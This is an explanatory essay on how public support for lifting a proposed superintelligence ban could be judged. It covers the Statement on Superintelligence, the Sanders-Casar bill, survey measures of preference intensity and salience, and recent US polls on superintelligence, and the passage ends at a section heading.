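# Preference intensity, issue salience and intense minorities in judging public support for superintelligence

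## The demand for public buy-in and the problem of unequal concern

Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have made building it their stated goal, and some of the people who think this is dangerous want governments to prohibit it. One possible condition for ending such a prohibition is that the public agrees to superintelligence being built. But public agreement can mean very different things, because people on the two sides of a question rarely care about it equally. Political scientists call the strength of a person's preference for one outcome over another its intensity. Unequal intensity has long complicated majority rule, and it matters here because a count of supporters and opponents leaves intensity out.

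### The Statement and its two conditions

The best-known demand for public agreement comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should stay in place until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

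The signatories are an unusual mix, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The count on the Statement's page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. These figures show that many people care enough to sign something, but they don't measure how many people disagree, or how strongly.

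The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that would be far better than any human at almost every kind of mental work, but it doesn't define buy-in, set a threshold for it, or give a procedure for finding out whether the public has bought in. It also doesn't specify whether "public" means, for example, Americans or everyone in the world. "Strong" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a large share of people support building superintelligence, that the supporters feel strongly, or that hardly anyone feels strongly against it. Whether a country where 60% of people would quite like superintelligence has strong buy-in depends on which meaning is used.

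Some of this vagueness was deliberate, or at least its defenders think it does no harm. The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that its purpose was to create common knowledge that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and that detailed policy could come later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, similarly argued that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the Statement, answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

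Tegmark's comparison with child labour works for starting a ban but helps much less with ending one, because nobody proposed allowing child labour again if the public came to accept it. A condition for lifting a ban is only useful if somebody can tell when it has been met.

Most of that argument concerned the safety condition. Ball wrote that he would not have objected to a flat "never". He objected to the requirement to prove safety first, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. One reader of the post attacked the buy-in condition, asking whether any technology had ever satisfied it, since fire, the printing press, television and cellphones had each set off a moral panic. That history may be right, but a panic doesn't by itself show that a technology lacked public buy-in. An alarmed minority can cause a panic over television while most households buy one.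 In that case, whether television had strong public buy-in depends on how much weight the minority's alarm gets, and the reader assumed that it gets a great deal.

People who have designed a prohibition in detail have also focused mostly on safety. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the Statement and quote both of its conditions. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with limits on the computing power used to train AI, inspections of AI chips, and an executive council whose first members would be those two governments. The halt would last until the world had dealt with the risk of catastrophe, which could take decades. That is a version of the first condition, but someone still has to design a version of the second, public buy-in.

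### A ban with no condition for ending it

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes a different approach. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, promised two measures that are easily confused: a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI more generally.

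Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violating the ban but no condition for lifting it, whether based on science or public support.

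A later Congress can repeal even a "permanent" law, so public opinion could still influence the outcome through elections. Sanders even said of the future of humanity that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". But the sponsors propose no test that, if met, would oblige anyone to reopen the question. Signatories of the Statement have accepted such a test in advance, at least on paper. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He leaves out the second condition, that even a perfectly safe superintelligence would need the public's support.

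The two texts also cover different systems. Sanders and Casar's early summary included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the bill text is narrower, applying to systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Even this narrower version covers systems that would not meet the Statement's definition. Someone could sensibly support building an AI that outperforms people at most things but oppose building one that far surpasses everyone at nearly everything, so anyone making a claim about public buy-in has to specify which systems it concerns.

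As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. It did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Associated Press story *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026) said its chances were slim in a Republican-controlled Congress. Those chances may improve somewhat when Democrats take over in January 2027, but attention has moved to other bills. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) named three serious proposals on frontier AI, and the Sanders and Casar ban was not among them. All three would let the government block dangerous models but would not outlaw superintelligence as such.

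A politician can have good reason to propose a bill even if it fails. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) treats the announcement as a sign that Sanders sees an audience "hungry" for much more aggressive AI policy. "Hungry" describes how strongly people feel, and a politician can build a campaign on a few million people who care intensely, whatever everyone else thinks.

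### What a headcount leaves out

Suppose two countries each vote on whether to allow superintelligence, and both vote 60 to 40 in favour. In the first country, the losers don't much mind. In the second, many of the losers expect to lose their livelihoods, and some expect superintelligence to kill their children. The winners there liked the prospect of faster medical research but would have made little effort to vote for it. Despite the identical tallies, most people would hesitate to say that the two publics had given the same answer.

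The countries match in the direction of opinion (which side each person is on) but differ in its intensity (how much each person cares). The second country has what political scientists call an intense minority, a smaller group that cares much more about the issue than the larger group opposing it. The larger group is a lukewarm majority, whose members hold a view but give it little weight.

Superintelligence seems prone to this sort of imbalance, because people disagree about what kind of event it would be. The Statement's preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence, through the loss of liberty and dignity, to human extinction. In a survey, the answer of someone who expects extinction counts the same as that of someone who expects a better phone assistant. People who want superintelligence may also feel strongly. Bengio, who signed the Statement, also thinks that advanced AI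 could lead to solutions to major global problems, and a person with an incurable disease might want those solutions very badly.

### Two cases

Two opposite situations bring out the difficulty.

In case (a), a mild majority favours building superintelligence and a passionate minority opposes it. A headcount would support building, but it may give too little weight to the strength of the minority's opposition.

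In case (b) the sides are reversed, with a mild majority opposed to building and a small, committed minority in favour. A headcount would favour keeping the prohibition, but the people who feel strongly, often with money behind them, want it lifted.

Current US polls look more like case (b). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarises a Future of Life Institute survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so the results should be treated with some caution, and one survey is not enough to establish how mild the majority's preference is. The commitment on the other side is easier to see. Companies have organised themselves around building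 superintelligence, and they have had support at the top of government, where President Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Case (a) is hypothetical for now, but there is some reason to expect opinion to shift towards it at exactly the moment when buy-in would matter. The Statement requires both scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. Scientists might one day agree that superintelligence was safe and controllable. If the 64% meant what they said, many of them would then lose their stated reason for objecting, and some might drift into mild support. The people still opposed would be those who did not believe the scientists and those whose objections a safety finding does not address, such as the loss of their work or of human dignity. The result would be roughly case (a), with a mildly supportive majority and a strongly opposed minority.

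Companies also have a motive to bring about such a shift. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled in the exchange that thezvi collected that people at the company used to talk of needing to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at about the human level). They worried that an angry public would not let them build it.

### One hundred citizens

To illustrate case (a), suppose that 60 of 100 citizens mildly favour building superintelligence and 40 oppose it. Each opponent cares twice as much about the outcome as each supporter, so if each supporter has a weight of 1, each opponent has a weight of 2.

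| | Citizens | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour building | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Oppose building | 40 | 2 | 80 |

By headcount, the public favours building superintelligence by 60 to 40. When the same opinions are weighted by how much each person cares, the public opposes it by 80 to 60, because opponents care twice as much on average.

The result flips because the opponents' extra concern more than makes up for their smaller number. The break-even ratio is how many times more intensely the average minority member must care for the two sides' totals to be equal. Here it is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. If each opponent cared only 1.4 times as much as each supporter, the opponents' total would be 56 against the supporters' 60, and both counts would favour building. In general, if the majority makes up a share *p* of the people who take a side, the ratio is *p* / (1 − *p*).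 It rises quickly as the minority shrinks, from about 1.04 when the split is 51 to 49 to 9 when it is 90 to 10.

In case (b), the same arithmetic favours the other side. If 60 citizens mildly oppose building and 40 favour it twice as strongly, the weighted count favours building by 80 to 60. Anyone who supports weighting because of its result in case (a) has to accept this result too. But the committed minority in case (b) is probably much smaller than 40 in 100, so its members would have to care many times more than everyone else to win a weighted count.

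Under either count, whether buy-in is "strong" depends on the threshold chosen. Sixty citizens in 100 are a majority but fall short of two-thirds, so under a two-thirds rule the opponents in the example would block building superintelligence even if nobody weighed how strongly they felt. A weighted count would need its own threshold.

The example also assumes the figure of 2, which would be hard to obtain in practice. It is valid only if different people's concern can be compared on a common scale and someone has measured it correctly. A survey that asks only whether people support or oppose building superintelligence cannot provide that figure.

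## Intensity, importance and salience, and how surveys measure them

In the hundred-citizen example, each opponent of superintelligence cared twice as much as each supporter. Surveys are the obvious source for a real figure like this, and pollsters have long asked people how much they care as well as which side they take. But "caring" can mean several different things, and it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

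### What "caring" can mean

| Term | What it describes | For superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which side a person is on | For or against building it |
| Extremity | How far a person's position lies from the middle of the options | Wanting a permanent worldwide ban, as opposed to a licensing scheme |
| Intensity | How strongly a person prefers one outcome to the other | How much worse life would seem to an opponent if someone built it |
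| Issue importance | How much weight a person gives the issue compared with other issues | Whether the person would desert an otherwise appealing candidate over it |
| Salience | How readily the issue comes to mind when a person thinks about politics | Whether the person would bring it up unprompted |
| Certainty | How sure a person is of being right | How confident an opponent is that building it would be a mistake |
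| Stake | How much a person stands to gain or lose, whatever that person feels or knows | Whether the person's job would survive it |

These often go together, but not always. Imagine a retired teacher who is horrified when an interviewer describes superintelligence and would give up a lot to stop it, but who doesn't think about the subject again for a year after the interview. The teacher's opposition is intense, but its salience is close to zero. Now imagine a call-centre worker whose job AI is likely to eliminate, but who has no view on superintelligence. This worker has a large stake but no preference, and so neither direction nor intensity. A pollster would record the worker as a "don't know", alongside people with no stake in the issue.

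Intensity, or how strongly someone feels about a policy, is easy to confuse with how extreme their position is. One person can choose a permanent worldwide ban in a survey but barely care when Congress passes a weak licensing law, while another wants that licensing law and would be furious at any alternative. Intensity also differs from certainty. A parent who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten is far from sure that superintelligence would do harm, but may still care more about stopping it than about any other political issue.

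The difference between intensity and importance matters most for a weighted count. An activist who cares strongly about a dozen causes might rank superintelligence sixth, while someone with little interest in politics might rank it first among issues they hardly care about. Superintelligence is more important to the second person relative to other issues, but the activist probably feels more strongly about it. A weighted count needs a measure of intensity, but most survey questions are better at measuring importance or salience.

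Researchers use these words inconsistently. Miller and Peterson (2004) list importance, accessibility (how easily an attitude comes to mind), certainty and extremity among the signs of a strong attitude. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations, which is close to what the table calls importance. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020), in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, reserve "salient" for issues on which the parties visibly differ. The questions put to respondents are therefore a better basis for comparing studies than the labels.

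### Issue publics

Few people have the time to care about every political issue. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that the public is divided into issue publics, each made up of the people who follow and care about a particular issue. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, write that this argument comes from an often-forgotten passage of a classic essay.

Converse analyzed repeated interviews with the same Americans, which included a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electric power. People's answers changed almost exactly as they would if one group had fixed views and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no real opinion on such questions, and that pollsters were wrong to place everyone somewhere on the scale. Across eight issues, no issue public included a clear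 majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth.

Random answers can make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose that 20 people in 100 have a settled view of superintelligence, with 15 against and 5 in favour, and the other 80 answer at random and split evenly. The poll will show 55 to 45 against, although the people with a settled view oppose superintelligence by three to one.

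This is probably too bleak as a general picture. Hanretty and colleagues point to newer studies in which a substantial part of the variation in people's stated positions reflects stable attitudes, even if those attitudes don't fit a consistent ideology. Still, superintelligence is a newer and stranger subject than housing policy, so at least some people very likely make up an answer on the spot.

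Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, developed the idea further, describing an American public made up of many small issue publics, with most people belonging to very few. Which ones they belong to depends on their self-interest, the social groups they identify with and their values. People who consider an issue personally important think about it often, and their attitudes to it are stable and hard to change. Ryan and Ehlinger identified issue publics in a new way and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more particular than researchers had assumed.

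A whole population can consist of small attentive groups. Suppose a country has 40 political issues, each with an issue public of 5% of the population. The average citizen then belongs to two issue publics (40 × 0.05 = 2) and cares deeply about both issues. A pollster who studied one issue at a time would find 95% of people indifferent to each, and might wrongly conclude that the citizens were apathetic.

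So a small issue public for superintelligence would not be evidence that the subject is unusually trivial. Many people in a lukewarm majority on superintelligence may be passionate about other issues, such as abortion or fishing rights.

### The "most important problem" question

The best-known measure of public concern is a question that Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, researchers sort the answers into categories, and an issue's score is the percentage of respondents who named it.

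Respondents to this question usually give a single answer, so if every citizen considered superintelligence the second most important problem, it would score zero. Answers also vary widely. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* analyses recent US surveys in which inflation was the most frequent answer, yet only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave it. A score of 1% for superintelligence would therefore look less small when compared with the top answer than with 100%.

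Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a working paper published as an article in 2005, made a more basic criticism. An issue can be important without being a problem, and the question mixes the two. Wlezien treats the degree to which an issue is an "important problem" for someone as a product:

important problem = importance × distance between what the person wants and what the person gets

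The most important problem is the issue with the largest product of weight and distance. Suppose a voter gives superintelligence a weight of 0.4 and the cost of living a weight of 0.2. Current policy, which lets companies build superintelligence, is 5 steps from what the voter wants, and prices are 4 steps from what the voter wants. The products are 2.0 and 0.8, so the voter names superintelligence as the most important problem. If Congress then prohibits building it, the distance and the product both fall to zero, and the voter names the cost of living instead, even though the weight on superintelligence is still 0.4.

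This would be a serious defect in a test of public buy-in, because the test would take place while superintelligence was prohibited. Opponents would already have what they wanted, so they would have less reason than supporters to name the issue. The open question would make them look less concerned than supporters even if both sides gave the issue equal weight.

Wlezien used Gallup data from 1973 to 2000 to check how much this confusion matters. He used an index of leading economic indicators as a proxy for how bad the economy was, and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a proxy for how threatening the world looked. Together, these two measures explained about 73% of the variation over time in the share of people naming economic problems, just under 60% for foreign affairs, and about 68% for every other kind of answer. So the share naming crime or education depended heavily on whether the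 economy and foreign affairs were going well. Changes in importance can explain at most the remaining variation, some of which is survey error.

Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" seems to make little difference. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the answers "strikingly similar" and judged that an effective measure of issue importance "remains elusive". People may not be describing their own concerns. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguishes a personal reading of the question (what matters most to me) from a contextual one (what is at the top of the national agenda). In data from the 2005 British election, people who knew little about the campaign's prominent issues often named them anyway.

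The open-ended question is therefore a reasonable measure of salience (what comes to mind) but a poor measure of everything else in the table.

### Importance ratings

A pollster can also name the issue and ask about it. A typical wording is "How important is this issue to you personally?", with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The pollster can score the answers from 1 to 5 and report the average, or report the share of people who chose either of the top two answers.

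Respondents are reluctant to call any issue unimportant, especially when its inclusion in the survey suggests that it matters, so importance ratings bunch together. In a 2016 survey reported in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (Leeper and Robison 2020), the average ratings of five issues ranged only from 2.97 for a Pacific trade agreement to 3.48 for both taxing the rich and fighting the Islamic State. Small changes in the question also affect ratings. Respondents who were told that the trade agreement was probably not relevant to them rated it less important, but their opinions of it did not differ significantly from those of other respondents.

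The standard test of these ratings is whether candidates' positions on an issue affect the votes of people who call it extremely important more than the votes of people who call it unimportant. In an early test with US election surveys from 1979 and 1980, Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, found no sign that voters put extra weight on the issues they called important. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, used better statistical methods and found more evidence of this effect. But as Leeper and Robison point out, the effect was significant in 8 of 13 cases when each issue was considered alone, and in only 2 once party and ideology were taken into account.

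Leeper and Robison then ran two larger tests. The first used US presidential election surveys from 1980 to 2008, which contained 48 questions where respondents gave their own position and said how important the issue was to them. For each question, they calculated how much closer the respondent was to one candidate than to the other. They placed each candidate at the average of where all respondents perceived that candidate to be, because voters tend to imagine that a candidate they like agrees with them. As expected, closeness affected votes more among people who rated the issue important in 36 of the 48 cases, but only 8 of these differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. On average, the effect of closeness was about 5 percentage points larger among people with above-median importance ratings than among those below the median.

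The second test was an experiment with 743 Americans in December 2016. About a week after giving their positions and importance ratings, they chose one candidate from each of five pairs of invented presidential candidates. Leeper and Robison randomised each candidate's party, personal characteristics and positions on five issues. On three of the issues, closeness to the candidate's position affected people's choices about equally, however important they had rated the issue. Among people who rated the issue important, closeness mattered more on taxing the rich and less on sending ground troops against the Islamic State, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment could detect other influences, since sharing a respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 22 percentage points.

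These results don't prove that importance has no effect on votes, because the estimates are imprecise and a list of five issues may miss the one a respondent really cares about. *Public issues or issue publics?* (Dufresne and Ouellet, 2018) concludes that earlier models underestimated the effect of issues on votes, and that the effect is clearer after improving the measurement and allowing for differences in salience between voters. But the results do count against using importance ratings as weights. If people who answer "extremely" vote much like people who answer "slightly", it would be odd to give their views several times the weight.

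Importance ratings do also seem to predict how readily people follow their party. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, surveyed the same people twice and found that those who considered an issue more important were less likely to change their position to match their party's. This matters for judging public buy-in, because consent means little if it disappears when a party leader changes position.

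### "Strongly" and "somewhat"

Many pollsters build a rough measure of intensity into the opinion question. They ask whether people strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose a policy, and compare the "strongly" shares on the two sides. Of the common survey measures, this one comes closest to measuring intensity. It also has the advantage of showing which side people with strong views are on, which an importance rating alone doesn't show.

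A "strongly" answer has no fixed weight relative to a "somewhat" answer. If the supporters in the hundred-citizen example answered "somewhat" and the opponents "strongly", the opponents would win if "strongly" counted twice as much as "somewhat", but lose if it counted 1.4 times as much. Nothing in the answers favours one weight over the other, so the result depends on which one the analyst chooses.

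People also use words like "strongly" differently. A respondent may tick "strongly" because they are certain, because the policy is far from their own position, or because they talk that way about everything. This is one reason Hanretty and colleagues prefer to list concrete policies and ask which is closest to the respondent's own view.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned Americans to one of three surveys. One group answered ordinary agree-or-disagree questions, another also rated each issue's importance, and a third spent a fixed budget on votes for or against each policy, an adaptation of quadratic voting. Both alternatives were better than the ordinary questions at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions. Together with Barber and Pope's result, this suggests that importance ratings contain real information, even though they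 predict votes poorly.

### Rankings, and the same hundred people twice

In a forced ranking, respondents put a list of issues in order of importance or choose the top three, so they can't call everything important. An issue's score is its average rank or the share of respondents who put it near the top.

A ranking shows the order of people's priorities but not the distances between them, so first and second place may be nearly tied or far apart. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) uses the example of ice cream, where asking people to rank flavours doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer each one. An issue's rank also depends on which other issues are listed. If a survey adds three popular issues, superintelligence can fall three places without anyone caring less about it.

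Rating and ranking can produce very different results. Suppose 100 people rate eight issues, including superintelligence, on the five-point importance scale, and then rank them.

| Respondents | Rating of superintelligence | Its place among eight issues |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Very important (4) | 7th |
| 20 | Moderately important (3) | 8th |
| 4 | Extremely important (5) | 1st |

On the rating scale, 80 of the 100 consider superintelligence very or extremely important, and the average score is 3.84 out of 5. In the ranking, only 4 of the 100 put it in their top three, and its average place is 6.96 out of 8. A campaign group could truthfully cite the ratings to say that four in five people think the issue matters a great deal, and an AI company could just as truthfully cite the ranking to say that voters put it near the bottom of their concerns.

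Nobody in the example has contradicted themselves. The 76 people in the first row consider superintelligence very important and six other issues even more important. Its rank below health care would matter to a politician who has time for only three bills, but not in a vote on superintelligence alone.

Neither number shows much about an intense minority either. The four people in the last row may be the whole issue public, and to learn anything about them a pollster would have to look at them separately and ask which side they are on.

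The preprint *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes a way to estimate both how people rank issues and how far apart those issues are in importance to them. Respondents would see two issues at a time and choose the more important one, and researchers would fit a statistical model to the choices.

### Inferring importance from choices

All the measures so far rely on people knowing how much they care and reporting it. Hanretty and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, because much of the thinking behind a choice is unconscious. They propose using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of policies and researchers infer from the choices what mattered to them.

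YouGov ran the survey in January 2018 with 6,070 British respondents. It covered 34 issues, each with five policies in a logical order. On Britain's relationship with the European Union, for example, the policies ran from closer ties to leaving the single market and all EU programmes. Each respondent first chose a preferred policy on each of seven randomly drawn issues. Then, on three separate screens, the respondent saw two invented candidates, A and B, with random positions on three of those seven issues, and said they would vote for A, would vote for B, or were not sure.

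The researchers have to ask for people's own positions first, because they need to know who disagrees with a candidate to measure how many votes the candidate loses over it. If half the public wants the death penalty and half doesn't, a candidate who supports it gains as many votes as they lose, and the average effect is zero even if voters care about nothing else.

The statistical model places the five policies for each issue along a line. A candidate loses appeal in proportion to the total distance between their policies and the respondent's on the three issues. If voters punish disagreement on an issue heavily, its policies end up far apart on the line. All 34 lines use the same scale, so gaps can be compared across issues.

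The importance score for an issue is then the average distance between the positions of two randomly chosen members of the public:

χ = Σ Σ πₖ πₘ |ψₖ − ψₘ|

Here ψₖ is the location of policy *k* on the line, and πₖ is the share of people who prefer it. The sum is over all pairs of policies. With only two policies, a distance *d* apart, and a share *p* of the public preferring one of them, the score is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 2, an evenly divided public gives a score of 1.0, and a public divided 90 to 10 gives 0.36.

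The highest scores went to the death penalty (0.85) and relations with the EU (0.84), followed by nuclear forces (0.75) and net migration (0.71). International trade scored lowest, at 0.30. The high EU score is unsurprising because Britain was negotiating its departure at the time, but Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969 and almost no politician was talking about it. When the same respondents were asked an open question about the most important issue six months earlier, 31% named Europe, 13% named terrorism after three attacks in the preceding four months, and another 13% left the answer blank. The open question identified issues in the news, while the choice experiment also identified an old disagreement that could change votes if the parties ever took opposite sides.

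Superintelligence could be a sleeping issue too. Few voters may name it now because candidates rarely offer them a choice on it, and a low score on the open question wouldn't show how voters would respond if candidates did.

The public or private organisation of the National Health Service ranked only 23rd, with a score of 0.41, even though British voters heavily punished candidates who wanted to privatise it. The score was low because most respondents agreed with each other. Almost 80% chose the two policies with little or no private involvement, and fewer than 5% chose the two with the most. The score combines how much people care with how divided they are, so if nearly everybody passionately opposed superintelligence, the issue would get a low score that could be mistaken for indifference. For judging buy-in, the distances between the policies are more useful than the final score.

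The method has other limits, most of which Hanretty and colleagues acknowledge. The candidates are imaginary and respondents know only three of their positions, so they may put weight on issues that they would ignore in a real election. The results can also depend on which policy represents each issue. A question about NHS funding, for example, might have divided people more than the one about private provision. The main results are averages over the whole public, so they don't show whether people on one side of an issue care more than those on the other. The researchers extend the model to compare groups by age, sex, education and attention to politics, and the same extension could in principle be used to compare opponents of superintelligence with supporters.

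### Which measure for which question

Each measure is good for something, so the choice depends on what a decision-maker wants to know about superintelligence.

| Question | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Is it on people's minds at the moment? | Open "most important problem" question |
| Would people's views survive a change in their party's line? | Importance rating |
| Do opponents express themselves more emphatically than supporters? | "Strongly" and "somewhat" shares |
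| Would people rather have politicians deal with something else first? | Forced ranking |
| Would it move votes if candidates disagreed about it? | Choice experiment |
| Would opponents lose more from building it than supporters would gain? | None of these |

The weighted count was meant to answer the last question, but no survey measure can. Suppose two voters, Kim and Lee, have the same opinions and the same relative priorities, but everything in politics matters ten times as much to Kim. They will name the same most important problem and rank every issue in the same order. If they choose carefully, they will also pick the same candidate from every pair, since multiplying all of a person's likes and dislikes by ten never changes which option comes out ahead. Their answers show how each person's concerns compare with one another, so the factor of ten cancels out.

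In Wlezien's formula, each person's importance weights must add up to 1, so a weight of 0.4 means 40% of however much that person cares about politics, which could be a lot or almost nothing. A fixed budget of votes works in much the same way.

Ratings at least allow Kim to give higher answers than Lee. But nothing ensures that they mean the same thing by "extremely." If each of them uses it for the things they care about most, their answers will be identical, even if one feels more strongly than the other. If their answers differ, they may feel differently or only use the word differently.

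A choice experiment might slightly reflect Kim's stronger feelings, because Kim might answer "not sure" less often. But someone who read the candidates' positions more carefully might also give that answer less often. Hanretty and colleagues found that people who follow politics closely seemed to put more weight on every issue, mainly because they were less often unsure, and careful reading is one of the explanations the researchers suggest.

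Hill observes that voters may lack both the self-knowledge and the incentive to report their intensity accurately. In an ordinary poll, a respondent gains little by exaggerating, but if importance ratings decided whether a prohibition on superintelligence ended, everyone with a preference would have a reason to tick "extremely".

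## How much people care about AI and superintelligence in recent polls

Most Americans polled about superintelligence oppose building it, at least for now, but how much they care is less clear. Polls on AI in general show a lot of worry, yet few voters place AI at or near the top of their concerns. The headline figures on superintelligence show only whether people support or oppose building it.

### Which side people are on

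In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% opposed building superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% included both people who wanted nobody to build it until it is proven safe and people who wanted nobody to ever build it. A test of buy-in would need to count these two groups separately.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of them must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They may have meant both answers as support for more caution, but the overlap suggests that many people have a general attitude to advanced AI rather than a settled view on a particular policy.

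Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill in September 2026, shortly after the sponsors announced it. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The question covered both the pause and the ban, so respondents could not support one and oppose the other. Some of the 25% may have objected only to the pause.

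The clearest question came from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm that surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, which is close to the Statement's definition. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

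The word "companies" may have affected the result. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents preferred that international scientific organisations and government regulators decide how advanced AI develops, and ranked the companies developing it fourth. So some of the 58% might accept superintelligence if it were built by someone they trusted more.

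The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports a higher figure in *The AI Safety Majority*. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, and few would want to defend the opposite of this one, so the result is better evidence that people want control than that they oppose superintelligence.

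The polls by Data for Progress and the Future of Life Institute also give a rough break-even ratio for case (b), in which the committed minority favours building. In the Data for Progress poll, the average opponent of the bill would have to care 2.7 times as much as the average supporter (68 divided by 25) for the two sides to balance. In the Future of Life Institute poll, the 5% who wanted the status quo would have to care almost 13 times as much as the 64%. This second ratio leaves out the nearly one-third of respondents who were in neither group, and it would be much lower if many of them wanted superintelligence under some regulation.

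### Slowing AI down or stopping it

Other polls suggest that the public holds less drastic views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic that AI would bring scientific advances but worried about jobs.

This is consistent with majority opposition to superintelligence. Someone can look forward to AI that finds new drugs, want companies to take their time developing it, and still not want anyone to build a machine that outthinks all of humanity. Most AI development doesn't involve superintelligence, or at least most people answering a survey about "AI" probably don't have superintelligence in mind.

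The CBS result is harder to reconcile with the 68% for the Sanders and Casar bill, because that bill would temporarily stop development of advanced AI. The choices offered to respondents may explain the difference. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. Data for Progress described a single proposal and asked whether people supported it. A voter who would most like a slowdown may still prefer a pause to nothing, and so support a pause when it is the only option offered.

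This could matter a lot for judging buy-in. A voter might choose to keep a prohibition if the only alternative is lifting it, but the same voter might choose slow development under strict supervision if a poll also offered that option. Only the first poll would show opposition to building superintelligence, even though the voter's preferences were the same in both.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked only about the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The sample was 2,140 adults, interviewed from 24 to 28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (AP-NORC, 2026). The finding is reliable on pace, but a person could think AI is developing too fast because of deepfakes or electricity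 bills rather than superintelligence.

### The same issue at 66% and at 4%

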